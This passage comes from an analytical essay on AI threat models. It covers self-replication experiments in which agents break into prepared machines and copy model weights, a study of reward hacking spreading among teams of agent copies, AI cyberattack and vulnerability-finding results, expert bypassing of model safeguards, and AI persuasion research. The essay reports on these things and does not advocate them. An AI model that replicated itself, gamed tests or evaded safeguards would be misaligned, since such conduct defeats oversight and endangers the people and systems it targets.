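The Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen, an open-weight model, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. So their scores measure skill at installing a model, and a Claude agent that succeeded would have installed one weaker than itself. GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in only 15% of its 82 runs, partly because it refused in 46 of them.

Breaking in was easier than copying. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs. It then handed the copying to a second agent, which found the model's files in only 26%. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, gained control in 81% of runs but finished in 13%. AISI also found that models do worse at the later stages, though the jump from 16% to 81% between two versions of Claude Opus suggests that the difficulty may not last.

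Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes without further human help. The team had prepared these machines, each with one easily exploited flaw and no defences, and had explicitly told the agent to replicate. They ended the experiment after the third copy.

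Like an epidemic, such a chain would grow only if each copy produced more than one other copy, on average, before defenders removed it. That would take at least four attempts per copy at a 33% success rate, and at least 17 at the 6% rate for Qwen3.5-122B on its third machine. Success rates against defended computers would be lower. The copies also need suitable hardware. Even Qwen3.6-27B ran on a specialised data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Most computers that malware infects could not run it, and the strongest models need far more memory.

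Even models that can copy themselves may not be inclined to do so. The UK AI Security Institute found no evidence up to late 2025 of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Air and colleagues cite experiments in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure, after researchers gave them access to a cluster of machines. The two findings are compatible because those researchers created both the pressure and the opportunity. Misuse is the nearer threat, since a person who wants to release a self-copying agent could tell it to replicate.

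Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed conflict. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it predates the strongest results in the table. Those results would resolve some doubts about whether AI systems can replicate, but not the reviewers' main concern, that tests in artificial settings may not predict what happens outside them. Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile given the risk less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, neither company now requires stronger safeguards or holds back a release because of a self-replication capability alone.

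For most threat models, copies run by an operator deserve attention first, because thousands already work together and anyone with money or an open-weight model can run some. Copies an AI makes of itself matter more where the threat model assumes defenders can end an attack by closing an account or switching off a server.

### How well copies co-operate

Sotala listed perfect co-operation among the advantages of digital minds, arguing that copies could share exactly the same goals. The 17 experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) give reason to doubt this. They tested whether agents would keep to a rule when their teammates broke it. Of the 20,111 agents involved, 16,129 ran on a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

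Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so any correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade tricks such as making the program recognise the test and return the expected answer. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the error. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' earlier work, with each program labeled "accepted" or "rejected". In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase in cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, where agents read that the system would accept any program that passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents who saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file and did not see it.

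Examples had a much larger effect. Once an accepted cheat was in the file, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Each cheat had shown them a method that passed the test.

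Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share cheating after three rounds was 12%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did if the system had accepted the cheat before the warning.

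These results are evidence against perfect co-operation. The agents had the same weights and the same rule, yet some cheated, some complied and some warned the others. The behaviour that spread was one their instructions prohibited, so neither a company nor a criminal could rely on such a team to stick to the plan. For example, a team of agents told to stay hidden might copy one member's easily detected shortcut because it worked.

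The same finding is less comforting for defenders of AI systems, because bad behaviour spread without any agent planning it. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs deliberately join forces, but a harmful habit could also spread through a large group by imitation. The experiments did not test whether agents would pursue a secret plan together for months, which is very different from imitating a shortcut.

The habit also failed to carry over in some conditions. When agents went straight on to a second problem with an empty file, the cheating rate was 70% among those whose first file had contained an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Restarting agents with clean records may therefore stop some bad habits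 from spreading, but it would also discard useful lessons.

Vaid's evidence comes only from programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the original cheat in most of the experiments. There was no human comparison group, so the results don't show that AI teams break rules more readily than human ones. Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

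### Shared faults

That contrast between models points to a weakness of copying: every copy has the same flaws. A company that replaced its team of GPT-5.6 Luna agents with Claude Opus 5.5 would have removed this particular problem from every member at once. Unlike ten thousand human burglars, who have different habits and blind spots, ten thousand copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, fall for the same trick and leave similar traces.

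Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the copies succeed and fail independently and 1 if they always do so together. The share of *n* copies that succeeds then varies from one situation to the next as much as it would among a smaller number of independent workers:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 10,000 copies and a correlation ρ of only 0.1, the effective number is about ten. The copies still do as much routine work as 10,000 workers, but they spread the risk that an approach is wrong only about as well as ten independent people would. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for agents in real attacks, and it would differ from task to task.

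Defenders can take advantage of the similarity between copies. A filter that recognises how one copy probes a network may catch the rest, and a trap that fools one may fool thousands. Defenders therefore have reason to study the models attackers are most likely to use, especially open-weight ones, which defenders can also download and test. An attacker can respond by mixing several models, retraining some copies or giving copies different instructions, much as OpenAI assigned different approaches to its groups of mathematical agents. All of these take effort, and different instructions don't change the underlying model.

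Defenders who rely on copies of one model have the same weakness. Suppose 100 electricity companies each have a 1% chance of a serious break-in this year. If the risks are independent, the expected number of break-ins is one, and the chance that ten or more companies suffer one is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 100 use the same AI defender, which has a single flaw that an attacker has a 1% chance of finding this year. The expected number is still one, but there is a 99% chance of no break-ins and a 1% chance of break-ins at all 100 companies. A threat model based only on the expected number would treat the two cases as equal, although a catastrophe is much more likely in the second.

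## Breadth of technical knowledge and finding flaws

Running many copies of a model multiplies whatever skill one copy has, so a threat modeller also needs to know what a single copy can do. One model can answer expert-level questions in many fields and search large technical systems for errors that specialists have missed.

An attacker using a model with broad technical knowledge may not need to recruit specialists. An attack on a power grid might require someone who can break into networks, someone who knows industrial control software, and an engineer who understands how blackouts spread. Any of them might go to the police when approached. If each independently has a 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 27%. A model that could stand in for all three would remove that risk, though the company running it might notice the questions and close the account.

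### Chemistry and biology tests

AISI compared models with PhD holders on two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. In biology, the PhD holders averaged 38%. Models in 2022 scored about 40% lower than the PhD holders in relative terms. By October 2025, the best scored roughly 61%, which is about 60% higher than the PhD holders' average. Models released since then probably score higher still.

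Breadth probably explains part of this lead. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory techniques, software tools and general knowledge, and a biologist who has spent ten years on one organism will be weak on many of them. Specialists would presumably do better if they answered only questions about their own work.

AISI's other tests come closer to laboratory work.

| Task | Compared with | Result by October 2025 |
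|---|---|---|
| Answering biology questions | PhD holders (38%) | Best models about 60% higher |
| Advising on failed experiments, in text | Experts (44% in biology) | Best models almost 90% higher |
| Advising on failed experiments, with photos | Experts (42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks) | Models ahead since mid-2025 |
| Non-experts writing a laboratory protocol with AI | Non-experts with only the internet | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol |
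| Novices doing hard laboratory tasks with AI | No comparison reported | Some novices succeeded |

Only the last two rows measure uplift, because they test what people can do with a model's help. In the protocol study, non-experts wrote step-by-step instructions for a virology task. Interpreting the odds ratio correctly probably matters more than its 95% range, since 4.7 times the odds is not 4.7 times the chance. If 10% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, that ratio would put the AI group at 34%, and if 40% had, it would put the AI group at 76%.

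Someone still has to carry out a feasible protocol. AISI scores protocols on a ten-point scale, where anything below five lacks an essential component, and it confirmed some of the scores by having a laboratory follow the instructions. This shows that the instructions can work when trained people follow them.

Novices face difficulties that a written test leaves out. A troubleshooting question describes a problem that somebody has already noticed, whereas a novice may not realise that anything has gone wrong. Some skills come only with practice, and mistakes may take days to show. Errors also accumulate, so someone with a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right completes all ten only 35% of the time. If advice from an AI raised each chance to 95%, the overall figure would rise to 60%, a large improvement that still leaves many failures.

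AI can narrow some of these gaps. A novice who can't describe a problem can now photograph it, and AISI designed its photo test around the questions a novice would ask. It also reports that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed in the laboratory. That could mean the advice helped, or that careful, persistent people both ask more questions and make fewer mistakes. The finding doesn't show the size of the uplift without success rates for a group that didn't use AI.

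Models also had trouble with long sequences, even on a computer. In a DNA design task, they could find the right components in online databases but struggled to assemble them into a complete design.

Safeguards are a further obstacle for novices. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the effort varies. An expert needed 10 minutes to extract answers about biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A novice would presumably need much longer. Safeguards on open-weight models are far weaker, because users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any monitoring.

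### Attacks on simulated networks

In computer security, a model can do the work itself, so a novice's lack of practical skill matters much less. AISI grades its security tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year's experience. By October 2025, the best completed half of them, and one model was the first to complete any expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years.

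A person who could do expert-level work would find most apprentice tasks easy, but the models failed half of them. "Expert-level" therefore describes the hardest tasks a model sometimes completes, and a threat modeller can't assume that the model will also complete the easier steps in an attack.

Simulated networks test whether a model can complete every step of an attack. *The Last Ones*, one of AISI's simulations, is a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI first tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That version finished the attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A later version of the same model doubled that rate, and AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new model release.

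AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models beat this harder network in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A team that had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol could reasonably have ruled out such an attack, but that conclusion would have been wrong one model generation later.

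AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show what someone could do with a stolen or unprotected model. The safeguards would make the same tasks harder for an ordinary customer. Better tools can also improve an existing model's performance. When AISI improved the software around one model in 2025, the model's success rate on a set of security tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best set-up reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

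### Searching software for flaws

A vulnerability is an error that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. Models can be better at finding vulnerabilities than at building exploits. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, but they worked only after researchers removed protections such as the sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised part of the browser can do.

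Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) call it "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside the model to help secure critical software.

A model can search many software projects for flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Claude Mythos produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. By late May, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. If the same share of the rest were real, there would be about 19,000 more flaws. But Anthropic prioritizes the most serious findings, so the reviewed ones are probably not a representative sample.

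Many of the flaws that automated tools find make the program crash. Fuzzing, a standard technique, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether any of them crash it. It is much less useful for finding logic bugs, in which the program runs smoothly but breaks a rule its designers had in mind. For example, an online shop might let a customer claim the same refund twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. If that result holds more widely, attackers won't need elaborate tools to search for logic bugs.

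### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is a harder test of whether AI can find what experts have missed, because cryptographers trust a scheme only after years of failed attempts to break it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two advances made with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The simplified version scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

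The two results differ in how easily outsiders can check them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. It is harder to check that an attack on AES is somewhat faster than earlier ones. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert often has to confirm that the claim it proves is the right one.

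On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had turned up flaws in certain cryptographic methods used online. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind the methods, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

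Anthropic and OpenAI did not name any algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings, so outsiders can't tell how much easier the weaknesses make an attack. Both companies said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

A mathematical weakness can be important without being usable. Suppose the best known attack on a cipher requires 2¹²⁸ steps, and someone finds one that requires 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack is about 268 million times faster, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. The announcement is therefore compatible with *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), which reported two days earlier that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern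 encryption, though they still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly.

The US government had made a similar judgement on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Its guidance told them to remove several methods not approved for government use, including some common on websites.

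The urgency makes sense because organisations usually take years to replace their cryptography. An adversary can also record encrypted messages now and read them once a better attack exists. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, when it had been several years away. The HAWK result shows that AI may find weaknesses in newer schemes too, so organisations would be wise to make the next replacement easier than this one.

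### Proving that software is safe

Defenders can use the same technical skill to rule out flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs use). Such formal verification had previously taken experts years, so it was impractical for most software.

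EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that programs at 239 entry points, taken from existing fuzz tests, would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash or memory error. A fuzz test can try billions of inputs and still miss the one that causes a crash, whereas a proof covers every input of the kind it describes. The work took a few weeks, and the proof checker Rocq verified the results.

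OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Rocq checks every step, so nobody has to read the proofs. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a library for reading a common data format.

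The proofs assume a simplified environment, in which a program does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux. Most phones and servers use other processor designs, so the proofs don't transfer directly to the versions people run. They also don't show that a library does what its users want; for example, a password checker that accepted every password could pass because it would never crash.

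In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They work for a company that sells verification, and they welcome AI's help with it. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. For example, someone still has to define what "safe" means for a power station before an AI can prove that the software meets the definition.

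Attackers usually have an advantage because they need only one flaw that defenders missed. Even a limited proof weakens that advantage by ruling out a whole class of flaws in the code it covers, however many agents an attacker uses.

### Where patches arrive in time

Most software has no such proof, so its safety depends on defenders finding and fixing flaws before attackers find them. Defenders currently have a head start because the strongest models are closed, and their developers can give defenders access first. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

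Suppose a defender uses a new closed model to find a flaw, and an attacker needs five months to get a model that can find the same one. A browser maker that fixes the flaw and updates nearly all its users within a month has protected them four months before the attacker gets that model. A hospital that takes two years to install the fix on its equipment is exposed for 19 months after the attacker gets it, so the early discovery has done little for the hospital.

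A published fix can also shorten the hospital's head start. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and AI speeds this up. They may then learn from the defender's fix about a flaw they would not otherwise have found for months. Keeping the fix secret would leave everyone exposed, so the hospital's best protection is to install it sooner or take the equipment off the network.

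However, copies of a model tend to notice the same things, which helps defenders. A defender who searches with a given model will probably find many of the flaws that an attacker would find with it, and fixing them removes the attacker's easiest options. This works best when defenders search with the model before attackers have it, and when someone has time to fix the flaws.

Repairs lag far behind reports. By May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports from the Mythos search and fixed 97 of the flaws. On 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities in 680 projects, with known patches for 629. At the pace of repairs between May and November, the remaining 4,458 would take almost four years to fix, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Anthropic may not know of every patch, but the backlog is plainly growing. Patches also protect only the people who install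 them.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they singled out hospitals and water treatment plants. Some signatories sell AI security tools, but their concern is consistent with the evidence on patching. A threat modeller should therefore estimate how long each target takes to install a fix, and give less weight to any single verdict on whether AI favours attack or defence.

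### Cheaper expertise or a new kind

Most of the evidence points to an advantage for AI in cost and coverage. Outside reviewers confirmed nine in ten of the software flaws they checked, so human experts could recognise the flaws once a model had pointed them out. Experts could probably have found many of the flaws themselves, but nobody had paid them to look. A specialist who spent a week on each of the 281 projects would need more than five years. In biology, a model knows more than any one PhD holder, but AISI did not compare it with a team of specialists who each answered the questions they knew best.

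Cryptography is the best candidate for a qualitative AI advantage over humans. Skilled people had good reason to attack widely used schemes and had spent years doing so, yet AI found weaknesses that no one had published. An intelligence agency may already have known of them. While the methods remain secret, outsiders also can't tell whether the models used ideas beyond human reach or just tried more approaches than people had time for.

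Easily available expertise mainly endangers systems that were safe because no skilled attacker would bother with them, such as a small water company's. Those systems need ordinary repairs. Expertise beyond that of the best humans would endanger systems that specialists have examined and believe to be sound. Defenders can't list the flaws in those systems in advance, but they can avoid relying on a single cipher and practise replacing ciphers before they have to.

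## Persuasion

An attacker who can't find a flaw in a system may still be able to persuade someone to open it. AI could have three separate advantages here. It could change one person's mind more than a skilled human would, hold very many conversations at once, or tailor each message to its reader. These advantages have different causes, though the lists of machine advantages mostly treat persuasion as a single ability. Skill in a single conversation is learned, while the capacity to hold many at once is structural because it follows from copying. Tailoring depends on both, since a model has to learn how to do it and run cheaply enough to do it for millions of readers.

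### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with AI models. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side of an issue, and then rated the statements again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could collect their fee after two turns. The team, which included researchers from AISI, measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

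Across the conditions tested, the average effect was 9.4 points. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. When the team contacted the GPT-4o participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. If other models' effects fade at the same rate, the average conversation leaves a shift of three to four points after a month.

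The experiments also compared ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, about equal in size but with different final training | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
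| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The second method had the widest implications for misuse because an attacker could use it without access to a leading company's model. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to change the participant's mind. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, from about six points to nine, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An attacker would still need data from a large number of real conversations to train the selecting model.

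Personal information made the model only slightly more persuasive, however the team supplied it. In the simplest method, the model received the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. More elaborate methods added nine facts, such as age, gender and party, and used them in training. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than one point. These figures exclude the tailoring that happens in any conversation when a model answers an objection the person has just raised. They also don't measure how persuasive an attacker could be after reading years of someone's private messages.

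Telling the model to provide evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use any psychological technique, such as storytelling or appeals to a person's moral values. Some of these techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

But the extra claims were less reliable. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. With the later GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. In such conversations, the AI made about 22 checkable claims, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

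The inaccuracy may be a side effect of producing so many claims rather than the reason they persuade people. When the team told one model to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Fact-checkers could therefore expose such a campaign without removing much of its effect, since the accurate claims persuade people too.

### AI against human persuaders

The Science study had no human persuaders, so it can't show whether AI is better than people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that did make the comparison, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates. They converted each result to a common scale, Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

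*g* = (average effect of AI − average effect of humans) / standard deviation

The pooled *g* was 0.02 in AI's favor, with a 95% range from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, AI would lead by half a point, with a range from about one point behind to two points ahead. The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, with AI doing better in some settings and worse in others.

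Later experiments found clear advantages for AI. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. In one experiment, chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees in their state. They raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points. A technical fault had blanked out the human video on that issue, so the team used a human effect of 9.7 points from an earlier study, which fell to 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two samples. The chatbots' effect was larger than either figure.

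The largest gap comes from a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When people used a search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one. The share was about the same with a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, but it rose to 61.2% when the chatbot was instructed to promote them.

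Three differences between the studies explain much of the disagreement.

| Study | AI's competition | Format of the AI's persuasion | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hölbling and colleagues | Human writers and debaters | Single messages in 7 of 12 estimates | GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 | No overall difference |
| Chen and colleagues | Campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds | Conversation | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and others | AI ahead by about 7 points on both issues |
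| Salvi and colleagues | A search page | Conversation | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and others | 61% against 22% |

One difference between the studies is what they compare chatbots with. Salvi and colleagues used a search page, which makes no attempt to persuade, so their result shows that a chatbot can steer shoppers, not that it would outsell a good bookseller. Many participants probably also had only weak preferences among unfamiliar books. Chen and colleagues' videos are a tougher comparison, and the right one for a political campaign deciding how to spend its money. But a person speaks perhaps 75 to 150 words in a 30-to-60-second video, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 and could respond to participants. A human canvasser given the same time as the chatbots might have been as persuasive.

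Format also matters. Most of the pooled estimates come from single messages, which Hackenburg and colleagues found to be much less persuasive than conversations. Hölbling and colleagues' own analysis estimated that conversation favoured AI by about half a standard deviation, after controlling for subject and AI model. They warn against relying on this result because they had only 12 estimates for a statistical model with several factors. The analysis also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than its successor, GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

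The age of the models probably matters too. Nearly half of the participants in the meta-analysis came from one 2025 study by a group that included Chen, Kalla and Le. It found no significant difference in persuasiveness between an older Claude model and campaign videos. When the same researchers used a very similar set-up with newer models, the AI was more persuasive. The newer models are the most likely reason, because the baseline and the format had hardly changed.

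However, newer models don't all respond to the same methods. Chen and colleagues reused Hackenburg and colleagues' instruction to argue from facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Claude was the most persuasive model family in both of their experiments, and Grok was the least. An attacker would therefore have to test a particular model to know which methods work on it.

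A few studies have compared AI with more skilled or more motivated persuaders. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), messages by GPT-4 were about as persuasive as those of professional political consultants. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with people who had an incentive to persuade, and found conditions in which the AI did better. People with an incentive try harder than volunteers, but they may lack the experience of a fraudster or a recruiter.

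Sounding persuasive is also easier for AI than arguing well. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, staged 192 debates among 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups based on older models such as GPT-4o. Members of the public who read excerpts ranked all nine AI set-ups above every student, but the students remained competitive when software judged the debates by formal rules of argument. The readers judged only who seemed more persuasive, and the study did not measure whether their opinions changed.

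### Influence campaigns outside the laboratory

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one in Russia and one in Iran, for running covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Both combined AI with older methods, and the older methods seem to have contributed more than AI did.

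The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies. They did better with articles written under the names of seven invented journalists. ChatGPT helped polish the articles and draft the pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. One outlet had almost two million Facebook followers.

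The Russian campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. They also used an invented identity to run a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center. The organisation's employees in Latin America produced much of what it published, rather than the AI, and apparently believed they were doing honest research.

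Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) adds that the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI rated the operation's spread Category 5, the highest rating of any campaign it has disrupted. It rated one campaign of Chinese origin Category 1 because that campaign stayed on a single platform and most of its posts got little or no response.

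These cases are weak evidence about whether the campaigns changed anyone's opinion. Likes and replies measure attention, and nobody surveyed the articles' readers. Operators who report to a superior have reason to exaggerate their success. OpenAI can see only the campaigns that use its models and that it detects, so operations that are better hidden or that run an open-weight model on their own computers would not appear in its reports. Even so, the same Iranian operators used the same AI to produce both the comments and the articles, and only the articles had a sizeable potential audience.

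### Attention and trust

Attention limits what a persuasive AI can achieve. Participants in experiments have agreed to take part and expect payment, whereas most voters have no reason to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, acknowledge that this could limit the effect in practice. A campaign's lasting effect on a whole population is roughly

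average shift = share of people reached × effect on each × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign gets 1% of an electorate to talk with an AI, each conversation has the average effect of 9.4 points, and 40% of that effect remains after a month. The electorate's average opinion would then have moved by about 0.04 points on the 100-point scale. Using the most persuasive AI that Hackenburg and colleagues consider would raise this only to 0.06. Reaching 10% of the electorate with the ordinary AI would raise it to almost 0.4, so an attacker would gain much more from a larger audience than from a more persuasive AI.

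Using AI to produce more text doesn't solve the problem of getting people's attention and may make it worse. If the number of political messages grows tenfold while people spend the same time reading, the average message gets a tenth of the attention. An AI system that people already consult avoids this problem because its users start the conversation. A company or government that secretly altered a popular chatbot would reach a large audience that already trusts the chatbot.

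Trust is scarce because it usually takes time to earn, so influence campaigns borrow it. The comments came from accounts with no reputation, but the invented journalists' articles carried the names of real publications. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes another Russian-linked front, the International Burke Institute, which listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts as affiliates, though none of them had heard of it. AI made it easier to produce text for such fronts but could not supply the reputations. Patient agents might eventually earn trust of their own, as the people behind the XZ Utils attack did, but none of the experiments tested a relationship longer than a few conversations.

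Concealment also weakens persuasion. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide that it was promoting certain books, the share of people who chose one fell from 61% to 41%. This erased about half of the chatbot's advantage over the search page, where 22% chose one. But the promotion was harder to notice, as only 15% of people reported any bias, compared with 22% when the chatbot promoted books openly. Warning people and labelling the sponsored books hardly helped, since 55.5% still chose one.

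### Which advantage has good evidence

The capacity to hold many conversations has the best evidence, because the experiments demonstrate it. Hackenburg and colleagues' models held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, which would have taken one person almost seven working years at nine minutes each. A million would take human canvassers 75 working years in total. If an AI wrote 750 words in each of those million conversations, its output would cost about $40,000 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most expensive public models. The text it read and any hidden reasoning would cost extra, but a small open-weight model would cost far less.

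The evidence that AI is more skilled than humans at persuasion in a single conversation is mixed. Recent models have been more persuasive than short campaign videos, and in some conditions AI has outperformed people who had an incentive to persuade. None of these studies compared a current model with a trained canvasser, a recruiter or a professional fraudster given the same time and format. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that AI could outdo even elite persuaders because it can produce relevant information almost instantly. That is plausible for arguments about policy, where facts work well, but less plausible for winning someone's friendship. The newest models in these experiments are about a year old, so the results don't rule out a larger AI lead today.

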